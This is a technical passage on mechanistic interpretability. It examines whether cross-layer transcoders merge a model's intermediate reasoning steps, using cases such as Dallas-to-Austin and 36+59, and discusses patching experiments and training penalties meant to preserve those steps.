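For one behaviour, researchers can compare a CLT with the original model's neurons rather than with a PLT. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this ability to neurons in the model's final MLP layers. These neurons make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely.

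The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small to see whether it would find the same mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the graph for the sentence about 1711. The researchers took the 16 features with the largest effect on each of the ten most likely answers. They measured how strongly each feature promoted every possible ending, using about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years.

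| Read layer | Starting years on which the feature acts | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | nearly all, with no clear pattern | above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 8 | nearly all, with no clear pattern | above about 15 |
| 9 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 7 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 8 | below 27 | low numbers, which is often wrong |
| 8 | odd years | even numbers |

Goodfire states the layer only for the feature in the top row. The other features' layers follow from their numbers if features are numbered consecutively through the layers, with 49,152 per layer. The top-row feature's number and stated layer fit this scheme.

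The CLT found relevant features without the laborious interventions of the 2023 study, but these features split up the computation differently from the neurons. The strongest ones promote large numbers whatever the starting year, so they can promote 62 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. Others act only in a small range around 11 and look like entries in a lookup table. The feature for even numbers has no clear counterpart among the neurons. It responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on "and" in "pros and cons".

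Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the way training rewards sparse transcoders. If so, PLTs should produce them too, but Goodfire didn't train any for comparison. Some of the narrowness also comes from how the features were selected, because a search based on one sentence about 1711 tends to find features that act near 11. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the one from 2023.

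The CLT's features match the neurons fairly well in location. They read at layers 7 to 9 of a model with layers 0 to 11, so the CLT did not move the comparison to the start of the network. There was little room for it to do so, however, because attention first has to bring the starting year to the final "17".

The agreement is also only approximate, because Goodfire counts everything a feature writes as coming from the layer it reads. The analysis measures only direct effects on the output, so it can't show whether the CLT left out an intermediate step.

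### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Other CLT graphs contain the intermediate step that a merger would remove. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the CLT's graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has a path from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

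The researchers then changed these features in the original model, Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

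Part of the agreement between the features follows automatically from the intervention method, but the changed answers come from the original model, so they are good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on which state it represents internally. A graph that ran only from Dallas to Austin would not have predicted that swapping the state changes the city.

Some evidence for such intermediate steps doesn't involve transcoders. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested separately whether a model internally identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder and whether it then uses stored information about his mother. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing genuine multi-step reasoning to varying degrees, depending on the context. The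 Texas step is therefore plausible, but a graph without such a step isn't necessarily wrong.

The shortcut is harder to interpret than the Texas step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues think the model uses it as a second route alongside the reasoning through Texas. It could equally be a partial merger, in which the CLT attributes to a Dallas feature some of what the model retrieves by way of Texas. The Gemma-2-2B graph for a similar prompt also has shortcuts. The public software for producing such graphs for Gemma worked only with PLTs at first, so that graph may well come from PLTs. If it does, writing to later layers can't be the only source of shortcuts. But a PLT feature can also read Dallas where the model reads Texas, so a shortcut in both graphs wouldn't prove that the model has one.

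The size of the shortcut can be used to test whether it is real. Suppose the graph assigns three quarters of the support for "Austin" to paths through Texas and one quarter to the shortcut. Removing Texas from the original model should then leave about a quarter of the support if the shortcut is real, and less if it is a merged step. Replacing Texas with California doesn't settle this, because strong California features could make the model output "Sacramento" even if some support for "Austin" remained.

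### 36+59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's CLT graph has several parallel paths. One finds the last digit using the feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9. Others estimate the size of the sum, using, for example, features for values near 92. The paths combine to give 95. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last layers, so here too the CLT has not moved the result to the start of the model.

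Suppressing features in Haiku affected the paths separately, much as the graph predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, but those for the approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. (The pattern isn't perfect. When they suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6+6 would give a last digit of 2.)

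Haiku also uses the combination feature outside plain arithmetic. In a text where the model had to supply the year 1995, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with features for 9 plus 9, and the answer became 1998. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 plus 5 make the model more likely to answer "9", but they also feed later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. A feature that had absorbed the whole path from one memorized sum to its answer could not be reused in these different ways.

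The evidence for a step between the two numbers and their sum is therefore strong, but what the model does in that step is less certain. Because of the parallelogram constraint, a CLT needs something like these combinations whether or not the model uses them. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in a study of individual neurons, which supports the CLT's version. But Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point to evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, and say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry.

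The number of steps a graph appears to show also depends on how people label its features. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature for 6 plus 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because they judged it by the text that tended to follow. That label would have made the graph seem to reach the last digit one step too early. They corrected it by testing the feature on every two-digit addition, but nobody can test a feature such as "present-tense verbs in a list" on every relevant input.

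### What the surviving steps rule out

The Dallas and addition cases refute the claim that CLTs always merge dependent steps, and a medical case is further evidence against it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms to Haiku, and asked which further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its graph runs through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis that was also active in the graph. CLTs can also preserve larger-scale structure in a model's middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the middle layers of multilingual models consistently form a space shared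 by all their languages.

None of this shows how often CLTs merge steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. A graph that had merged its most interesting step would probably have looked dull and been left out of the paper. The critics' example is selective in the opposite direction. They became suspicious because results that looked solid with PLTs often didn't appear with CLTs, and the license prompt is one where the two disagree sharply.

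A fair count would require choosing prompts before anyone had seen the graphs, then tracing each prompt with both tools. The closest work from 2026 is a study of image models by Chatzoudis and colleagues, who trained CLTs and PLTs with the same sparsity rule and compared how well each could replace the model's MLP layers. The two did about equally well. Both stayed close to the original model's accuracy when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer for every token. The researchers then dropped the PLTs because only CLTs show contributions from one layer to another, and they did not trace any image with both. Making this comparison for language models no longer requires much new software, since the public library for making these graphs now supports both kinds of transcoder.

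Even then, a step can be missing from a CLT's graph for reasons unrelated to merging. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which year World War II ended and offered three answers, labelled A to C. Haiku correctly replied "B", but the graph shows little more than the model copying that letter. It omits how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step affects the answer through attention, which the graph takes as given. A PLT graph would have the same gap.

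The model may also never have taken the step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined rhyming couplets written by Haiku. In only about half of the poems, they found features for the coming rhyme word, such as "rabbit", active before the second line began. In the other half, they say, either the CLT lacked features for the planned word or the model had not planned one.

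## Interventions in the original network

Defenders of CLTs reply to such disagreements that an attribution graph is only a starting point. In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues say that graphs offer "circuit hypotheses", which researchers then validate and refine, for instance by intervening in the original network. On this view, a merged step does limited harm because predictions from a wrong graph will fail. But the usual experiments would often give the same result whether or not a CLT had merged a step, so analysts cannot rely on them to catch the error.

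### Why a CLT feature is hard to perturb

An experimenter can change a PLT feature's single write and let the rest of the network respond. But an edge from a CLT feature sums the feature's writes at several layers, so changing one write tests only part of the edge.

Adding the feature's vector at every layer while the network runs can count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, what layer 2 adds may cause what layer 3 adds. If so, layer 3 already responds to the vector the experimenter adds at layer 2, and the experimenter then adds another vector at layer 3 on top of that response.

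The error grows with depth. Suppose layer 1 adds one unit of a concept, and each later layer adds half of whatever amount it finds. A CLT feature that fits this perfectly writes 1, 0.5, 0.75, 1.13 and 1.69 units to layers 1 to 5. Adding those writes during a normal run gives far too much:

| After layer | Amount in the network itself | Amount if the experimenter adds every write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
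| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 5.06 | 11.81 |

In true cross-layer superposition, nothing is counted twice, because the later layers don't respond to what the earlier ones wrote. Whether the simple method is safe therefore depends on whether the model has true cross-layer superposition. Since that is the point in dispute, experimenters need a method that works in either case.

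### Constrained and iterative patching

Anthropic's usual method is constrained patching. For a feature that reads at layer 1 and a patch that ends at layer 5, it works as follows:

1. Run the original network on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation $a$. For each layer from 1 to 5, add the resulting change in the feature's write to the recorded output: $\tilde{y}^{\,\ell}=y^{\ell}+(M-1)\,a\,d^{\,\ell}$.
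3. Run the network again with the first five MLP outputs held at these values and with the recorded attention patterns.
4. From layer 6 on, let each MLP compute its own output, and measure what changes.

Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to $-1$ reverses it. Layers 2 to 5 can't respond to the patch, so nothing is counted twice. In the example above, adding the feature this way gives the correct 5.06 units after layer 5.

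The method also blocks some effects an analyst might want to see. If the patch weakens a feature that reads at layer 3, the weakening can't change the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because the experimenter has already fixed them. Extending the patch to the last layer would fix every MLP output, so nothing in the network could respond. This is why Ameisen and colleagues say a feature's entire effect is hard to measure.

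Iterative patching lets effects spread within the range. The experimenter changes the layer-1 feature and computes the new residual stream at layer 2. The CLT's encoder then recomputes the activations of the features that read there, including some that were inactive before. Their new outputs alter the stream at layer 3, and the experimenter repeats the calculation up to layer 5. The resulting stream goes back into the original network, which computes the remaining layers. Each round of encoding and decoding adds error, and the patch no longer isolates one feature, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer the constrained version for checking edges.

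Constrained patching and iterative patching test the original network only in the layers after the patched range. Within that range, constrained patching imposes the CLT's writes, and iterative patching uses the CLT's features to calculate how the layers respond. If the CLT has merged Texas into a Dallas feature, both methods include that merger in the experiment.

### Direct edges are nearly certain to pass

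Ameisen and colleagues point out that their experiments are also limited as tests of direct edges between two features. When they freeze attention, an experiment is almost guaranteed to confirm such an edge, and it is certain to do so if the patch ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input.

Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the input of feature B, everything else contributes 2, and B's threshold is 0. Multiplying A by $-1$ changes its contribution to $-3$, so B's input falls from 5 to $-1$ and B turns off. This result follows from A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and the frozen linear routes between them. Two features with random vectors would pass the same test, although they would give no information about how the network works.

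Suppose the graph claims that A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Inhibiting A then weakens B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so only the effects on C and on the word test the graph. These are knock-on effects, meaning that they pass through at least one further feature. In the addition example, suppressing the features for a final 6 was almost bound to weaken the feature for 6 plus 9. Haiku then answered 98, which was not guaranteed, so that result provides most of the evidence.

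Experiments can also test whether two groups of features affect each other. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Michael Jordan's name, and both lead to "basketball". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the sport features and the Jordan features in turn. Each time, the support for "basketball" changed a lot, while the other group changed comparatively little. If the CLT had hidden a strong dependence of one path on the other, the other group should have changed more.

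Fewer of these tests apply to a graph with merged steps. A faithful graph of the Dallas sketch implies that removing Dallas will remove Texas, and that losing Texas will then remove "say Austin". The merged graph has one feature with a direct edge to the answer, so it yields no prediction about a knock-on effect. Passing the usual tests is therefore stronger evidence for the steps in a graph than for the absence of steps between them.

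### Sweeping over layers

Constrained patching requires choosing an end layer, and Ameisen and colleagues usually try many. In their experiments on groups of features, they report the layer range that suppresses the answer most. They say their validation is coarse partly because they choose the range this way, perturb whole groups of features at once, and mainly check the direction of the effects.

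Varying the layer where a patch ends can help locate a computation. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the network should complete the acronym with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" mostly act through features for outputting an A in the right place, then "DA", then "DAG", all at layer 13 or later. The graph therefore implies that the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature should level off for patches that end before layer 13 and shrink for patches that end later. It should shrink because a patch that covers the later layers prevents them from responding to the suppression.

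If the network instead used a lookup table and did not depend on the intermediate features, the effect would grow until the last layer, because each additional layer in the patch would remove more of the "Analytics" feature's own writes. The shape of the curve is therefore evidence about where the network responds, though it points to a band of layers rather than a single one.

Reporting only the largest effect discards this evidence. Take the merged CLT for the Dallas sketch, whose one feature writes Texas at layer 1 and "say Austin" at layers 2 and 3. Removing that feature with patches of different lengths gives these scores for Austin:

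| Patch ends at layer | Score if the merged graph were right | Score in the actual network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the merged graph were right, layers 2 and 3 would each write "say Austin" from Dallas alone, even after the experimenter removed Texas. In the actual network they depend on Texas, so a patch at layer 1 is enough to remove the answer. The two columns differ clearly in the first row, but the largest effect in both is a fall from 2 to 0, so an experimenter who keeps only that result can't tell the networks apart.

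The sweep is even less informative about a feature's read layer. A patch changes what a feature writes and where, but the calculation doesn't use the layer at which the CLT read the feature's input. Suppose a feature reads at layer 1 and supplies what the network computes at layer 8. A patch over layers 1 to 10 still puts the change at layer 8, so a good result would seem to confirm a graph that places the step at layer 1. A successful intervention therefore shows that the feature's writes matter somewhere in the chosen range, but not that the network computed the feature where the graph puts it.

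Experimenters also have to choose the strength of the patch. Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently use negative multiples. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for saying an A had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by $-5$ had a visible one. They suspect that their features capture the real mechanisms incompletely, so a perturbation has to overcompensate. This is plausible, but a large negative activation also puts the network in a state it rarely or never reaches on its own. The direction of the response may still be informative, but its size is a poor measure of how much the feature contributed on the original prompt.

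### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues also ran tests without hand-picking favourable cases. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in the features after it. Each patch ran from the feature's read layer to two layers later, a choice they call arbitrary. They compared the size of each change with the influence the graph assigned between the two features, counting all paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they agree completely, averaged 0.72.

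This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information, but the correlation mixes easy and hard predictions. Some of the pairs have a strong direct edge, and the method nearly guarantees that the predictions for those pairs are right. The test also covers only features that the CLT has. If the CLT has no Texas feature on a prompt, there is no Texas activation to measure, and the missing step can't lower the correlation.

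In a related test, again on 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature and measured how much the network's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's total influence over all paths predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than its activation. If the intermediate steps in the graphs were mostly fictitious, adding the paths through them should not have improved the prediction. The result therefore supports many of the steps the graphs show, but it doesn't measure how many they leave out.

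The broadest test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models, perturbed them in the same way at one token position, and followed the resulting changes from layer to layer. The perturbation was a feature's encoder vector, a random direction, or a change to an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic of the three.

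One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that cosine similarity, even a vector of the best possible length would have an error of $1-0.8^2=0.36$, so nearly all the error at this point comes from the direction of the change, not its size.

The two models diverge considerably over further layers. The agreement in direction declines gradually, but the size of the change can become badly wrong, and more so for larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. The original network recalculates its normalization after a perturbation, which can dampen a large change, while the local replacement model keeps the old values. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that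 stored normalization values no longer represent the network if an intervention would have changed them substantially. That error is unrelated to merged steps, so we can't infer from the divergence alone how often CLTs merge them.

Removing single features can also reveal very little. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tested a method that ranks CLT features by the effect of removing each one, and found that most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy among CLT features. If several features support the same result, removing one may change nothing even when the group is essential. This is a good reason for Anthropic to perturb groups, and it makes a null result for one feature weak evidence against a graph.

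The critics had hoped that CLT features would be easier to steer, because a CLT represents a concept once instead of repeating it at each layer. They often found the features harder to steer. They don't regard this as proof that CLTs are unfaithful, and the difficulty could come from redundancy, double counting or merged steps.

### The same test on per-layer transcoders

If merging were the main reason a CLT's responses drift from the original's, PLTs should do much better, since they can't write to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found broadly similar cosine similarities for the two. One layer after the perturbation, the PLTs had a lower normalized error. After several layers, errors grew slightly faster in the largest PLT replacement models than in the CLT's. The researchers think the CLT may benefit from its shorter paths.

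Over a distance of several layers, PLTs predict the effects of a perturbation no better than CLTs do. This weakens any claim that CLTs are less faithful than PLTs in general.

This result doesn't rule out that CLTs misrepresent some multi-step computations, because two tools can have the same average error for different reasons. A PLT passes a concept through a feature at every layer, and the small errors at each layer add up. A CLT avoids many of those errors but may skip a layer that matters. The PLTs' advantage at one layer's distance fits this explanation, although it could have other causes. The averages also cover all kinds of perturbations, so a CLT that handled most of them well but failed badly on a few two-step chains could still score about as well as a PLT. Those few failures would matter more than the average to an analyst who wants to know whether the network computed Texas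 before Austin.

### Cutting one layer off from another

The experiment most directly relevant to the dispute, and the one the critics prefer, removes the earlier layer's result from the later layer's input and changes nothing else. Setting an intermediate value to zero in the critics' Boolean network was a simple case of this.

For a CLT feature that reads at layer $\ell$ and writes to layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, one could measure the share of the later write that survives the cut:

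$$R=\frac{\big(d^{\,\ell+1}\big)^{\!\top} f_{\ell+1}\big(x^{\ell+1}-a\,d^{\,\ell}\big)}{\big(d^{\,\ell+1}\big)^{\!\top} f_{\ell+1}\big(x^{\ell+1}\big)}$$

Here $f_{\ell+1}$ is the original MLP, not the transcoder. The denominator is how much that MLP normally writes in the feature's direction, and the numerator is how much it writes in that direction when the feature's earlier write is missing from its input. $R$ would be 1 for the forty date-detecting neurons spread over two layers and 0 for the merged Dallas feature. A value between 0 and 1 would mean the later layer uses both the original input and the intermediate result.

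A low $R$ shows that the later layer depends on the earlier one. Amplification also produces this dependence, so the analyst still has to check that the later layer writes something new. If there are other layers between the two, the intermediate result may also reach the later one through them, so the analyst has to cut those routes too.

The formula removes a vector that comes from the CLT. If the CLT's decoder captures Texas imperfectly, some of the Texas information stays in the residual stream, and the later layer looks more independent than it is. Path patching avoids this problem. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the experimenter replaces only what one component of the network passes to another, usually with the value from a different prompt, and measures the effect on the output.

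In the Dallas sketch, the experimenter could give layer 2 the output that layer 1 produces for Oakland while leaving Dallas itself in the stream. If layer 2 then writes "Sacramento", it was reading the state, whereas if it still writes "Austin", it was reading the city. This test doesn't use a transcoder. In a real network, several layers may write the state, and attention may copy it to other positions, so the experimenter would have to replace the state along many routes at once.

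No published study appears to have run this test on a CLT feature in a language model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the test only for the Boolean network, and Barez and colleagues still list how to reliably detect unfaithful CLT explanations as an open question. The test is probably technically feasible in language models, since path patching is an established method and trained CLTs for small open models are public.

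The nearest experiment, in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), tested whether Gemma 2 2B, when writing rhyming poems, chooses a rhyme at the end of one line, before it writes the next. The paper's earlier tests wrote the decoder directions of CLT features into the network. If such a test has no effect, the network may not plan, or the researchers may have picked the wrong features. To rule out the second explanation, they replaced the network's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme.

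Replacing the state at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme of the next line in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. Replacing the state one layer at a time changed the rhyme in 10 lines. To check the method, the researchers replaced a prompt's state with its own, and the output stayed the same in all 42 runs. The weak result at the line break is therefore unlikely to come from a poor choice of features, and it suggests that this small model stores little or nothing about the coming rhyme there.

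The experiment shows that researchers can test a claim about location without relying on a transcoder. It doesn't test whether one layer depends on another's result, because the new state reached every later part of the network, not just one MLP.

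## Changes to training meant to preserve intermediate steps

If the sparsity penalty makes CLTs merge steps, a CLT trained with a different penalty should merge fewer of them. Changing the penalty therefore tests the critics' explanation and might also fix the problem. The critics proposed several changes but had not yet tried any of them systematically. Most of the trials others have run did not measure whether steps were merged.

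### Charging for each write

The critics think the most promising change is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, so that $n$ equal writes count as $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$.

One researcher tried this while training CLTs for Alibaba's open Qwen 3 models and reported, in an informal comment without figures, that it made little difference to how unevenly L0 was spread across layers. The researcher also said that decoder lengths varied more, which made it harder to choose the coefficient $\kappa$ inside the tanh.

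A calculation suggests one possible reason for this result, though nobody has checked it on the Qwen CLTs. Let $s$ again be $\kappa$ times decoder length times activation for a single write. At $s=2$, the tanh has almost levelled off, so a second write adds only 0.035 to the penalty even when the lengths are summed. For the second write to add 0.964, as a new feature would, each written layer would need its own tanh term. The three transcoders for the Dallas sketch would then have these penalties:

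| Penalty at $s=2$ | PLT | CLT that keeps Texas | CLT that merges Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint length, one tanh per feature | 2.892 | 1.957 | 0.998 |
| Summed lengths, one tanh per feature | 2.892 | 1.963 | 1.000 |
| One tanh per written layer | 2.892 | 2.892 | 2.892 |

Summing the lengths has little effect here, but it matters much more for weakly active features. At $s=0.1$, it raises the merged CLT's penalty from 0.171 to 0.291, close to the PLT's 0.299. The outcome on Qwen 3 may therefore have depended on how strongly the features typically fired, which the comment omits.

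Using a separate tanh for each layer removes the incentive to merge Texas, but also the incentive to absorb the amplification at layer 3. The three transcoders then have equal sparsity penalties, so the choice between them depends on other factors. One of these, the limited dictionary size, still favours merging, because the merged CLT needs one feature and the PLT needs three.

The separate terms would have a clearer effect on features that make many small writes. A feature with one write at $s=2$ and 16 more a tenth as long has a standard penalty of 0.973, barely above the 0.964 for the main write alone. Using a separate tanh for each written layer would raise the penalty to 4.12.

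Testing this on the critics' Boolean network would take little compute. But a different penalty might not help there, because the faithful solution already had fewer active features than the one training found. If the CLT still skipped the second layer under the new penalty, the cause would more likely be how the layers learn together.

### Making every layer use its features

The critics also suggest penalizing an uneven L0 across layers, but warn that this could force spurious features onto a layer that does very little. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version of this idea, which keeps the ten most active features at every layer. They compared it with keeping the 360 most active features for each token, regardless of layer, in CLTs trained on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base.

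The even rule gave slightly worse results. It left 27.64 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.07 percent for the free rule. On 100 prompts, its average replacement score was 0.577, compared with 0.617 for the free rule. Part of that gap may come from longer paths, which lower the score even when they are correct. The even rule's lower completeness (0.894 against 0.902) would by itself reduce the score from 0.617 to about 0.59, by a rough estimate.

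The critics' GPT-2 CLT had concentrated its features in the first layer, but the CLT under the free rule gave 12 to 14 active features to most layers from 10 to 22, with the most in layer 16. These middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features correlated at 0.85 with each layer's error under the even rule. But layer 3 received 13.8 features despite its low error, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both exceptions to the long-range writes that the critics had described, which need few active features.

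An uneven L0 therefore has at least two causes, and a penalty on unevenness would reduce unevenness from either one. This offers another explanation for the Qwen 3 trial. If much of the spread in L0 reflects how hard each layer is to reconstruct, changing the decoder penalty would leave that spread in place even if it reduced merging.

The free rule might even encourage merging. It ranks features by activation times the length of their concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes equally to 36 layers scores six times as high as one with the same activation that makes a single such write. Writing to many layers adds little to the standard penalty, but under this rule it makes a feature more likely to be selected.

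Zhuo and colleagues did not test whether an even L0 prevents merging, so this remains unknown. Late features that must fire could fill in details while early features still supply the main result. An even L0 reduces accuracy only slightly, so it would be worth testing for merged steps under both rules.

### Limiting how far a feature can write

Another proposal gives each feature a window of $k$ layers to which it can write. For a model with $n=80$ layers and $k=5$, the critics count $n\cdot k=400$ decoder matrices in place of roughly $n^2=6{,}400$. Features can't write backwards, however, so the formula that Draye and colleagues give for a full CLT,

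$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+n,$$

yields 3,240 matrices, and the saving is about eightfold. It is smaller in shallow models. If the window includes the read layer, the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B need 70 matrices instead of 136.

A window limits how far a step can be misplaced. With $k=5$, a feature can't help reconstruct an MLP output more than four layers after the layer it reads from. Steps within four layers of each other can still merge, and the whole Dallas sketch fits inside such a window.

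Narrowing the window to two layers doesn't solve the problem, because the layer-1 feature can still write Texas to layer 1 and "say Austin" to layer 2. It can't reach layer 3, so a second feature has to read "say Austin" there and repeat it. The longest path now has the right number of features, two, but the CLT still merges the real step from Texas to "say Austin" into the first feature, and the second feature only amplifies "say Austin".

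A window also doesn't prevent a feature from reading the wrong input. Like a PLT feature, a CLT feature at layer 20 could still read Dallas where the model reads Texas, though the CLT would gain little from this.

A window brings back some repetition. If a model strengthens one concept through all 80 layers, a full CLT can represent it with one feature, a CLT with a five-layer window needs 16, and a PLT needs 80. The critics expect a window to prevent the worst cases, because many of the mergers they noticed involved writes across many layers. No published trial appears to have tested this by comparing CLTs with and without a window.

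### Adding a loss for faithfulness

The critics' remaining proposal is to reward features whose activations follow those of real neurons. Their Boolean network shows that this reward would need careful design. The merged feature for the input $(1,-1,1,-1)$ fires on one of the 16 inputs. Neuron $e$ in the first layer and neuron $i$ in the second each fire on four inputs, including that one. The feature correlates equally with both neurons, at about 0.45, so rewarding correlation with any neuron would not push the CLT to use a second-layer feature. The loss would have to require features that read at the second layer to follow $i$.

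In a language model, this requirement would also penalize good features, because a concept in superposition is spread over many neurons and no single neuron tracks it closely.

An auxiliary loss has helped with the related problem of making replacement layers work alongside a model's original ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse adapters that approximate the layers of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers replaced only some of the layers with adapters and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they left out the auxiliary loss, called the bridging loss, the adapters' internal states still had low error, but the predictions under partial replacement became much worse.

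A CLT with merged steps could pass that test. In the Dallas sketch, the merged CLT predicts every MLP output exactly, so any mixture of original and replaced layers gives the right answer. The test detects layers that rely on one another's errors, which is a different fault.

### Training on the final prediction

Training a transcoder end to end, so that it only has to preserve the model's final prediction, seems to make such faults worse. The transcoder no longer has to match every MLP output, and that requirement is the main limit on how much its computation can differ from the model's.

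Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained PLTs and CLTs in this way on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They trained one version with inputs from the original model's residual stream and another with inputs from a stream that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful set of transcoders should do about equally well in both conditions.

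Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained to read the model's original stream raised its prediction loss by as little as 0.18 when tested that way, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could build up from layer to layer. PLTs trained with accumulated errors failed when they read the original stream, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP.

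End-to-end training also made the features depend more on the random initialization. The average cosine similarity between a CLT feature and its nearest counterpart in a CLT trained from a different initialization was 0.61 with the usual layer-by-layer loss and 0.35 with end-to-end training.

Draye and colleagues tried to optimize the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy. Even a stable version would be a poor way to fix merged steps, because shorter paths raise the score whether or not the model actually performs the steps they leave out.

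### Matching how each layer responds

The proposal with the best experimental support comes from Olah. As well as the outputs, it compares the Jacobians $J$ of the MLP and the transcoder, which record how each responds to small changes in its input. The added loss is

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared differences between all entries. Calculating every entry would be very expensive, so Olah estimates the sum with random vectors $v$:

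$$\mathbb{E}_v\,K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each $v$ is a small random change to the input, and $K$ is a constant that corrects for the scale of these vectors. The average of the estimate over many such changes equals the full sum.

The absolute-value network with the memorized point $p=(1,1,1,0,\ldots)$ shows why this can work. At $p$, each of the first three outputs depends only on its own input, so that block of the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder's memorizing feature responds to the sum of the three inputs, so with $\lambda=1$ all nine entries in the same block of its Jacobian are 1. The six off-diagonal entries are wrong and give a loss of 6. A single push along $v=(1,-1,0,\ldots)$ can reveal the difference, because the network's first output rises and its second falls, but the sum of the inputs stays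 the same and the transcoder's output doesn't change.

Adding this loss removed the memorizing feature but left the ordinary features slightly rotated. Olah notes a possible loophole, in which a transcoder forms features with large weights and very negative biases, which act as high thresholds. These features barely fire, so they incur little sparsity penalty, but they respond strongly to small changes. A tanh penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features.

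Olah's network has one layer, so it can't show whether the method would expose a merged step. The equations indicate what such a method would have to compare. It isn't enough to change the amount of Dallas at the start and compare the final outputs. The model and the merged CLT would both change "say Austin" by the same amount. The informative comparison changes only the input to a later layer and holds the activations of earlier features fixed:

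$$J_{\ell}=\frac{\partial f_{\ell}}{\partial x^{\ell}},\qquad \hat{J}_{\ell}=W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}\,\frac{\partial a^{\ell}}{\partial x^{\ell}}.$$

Suppose layer 2 of the Dallas sketch writes "say Austin" in proportion to the amount of Texas. Then $J_2$ maps a change in Texas to a change in "say Austin". The merged CLT has no feature that reads at layer 2, so $\hat{J}_2$ is zero and the loss penalizes the merger.

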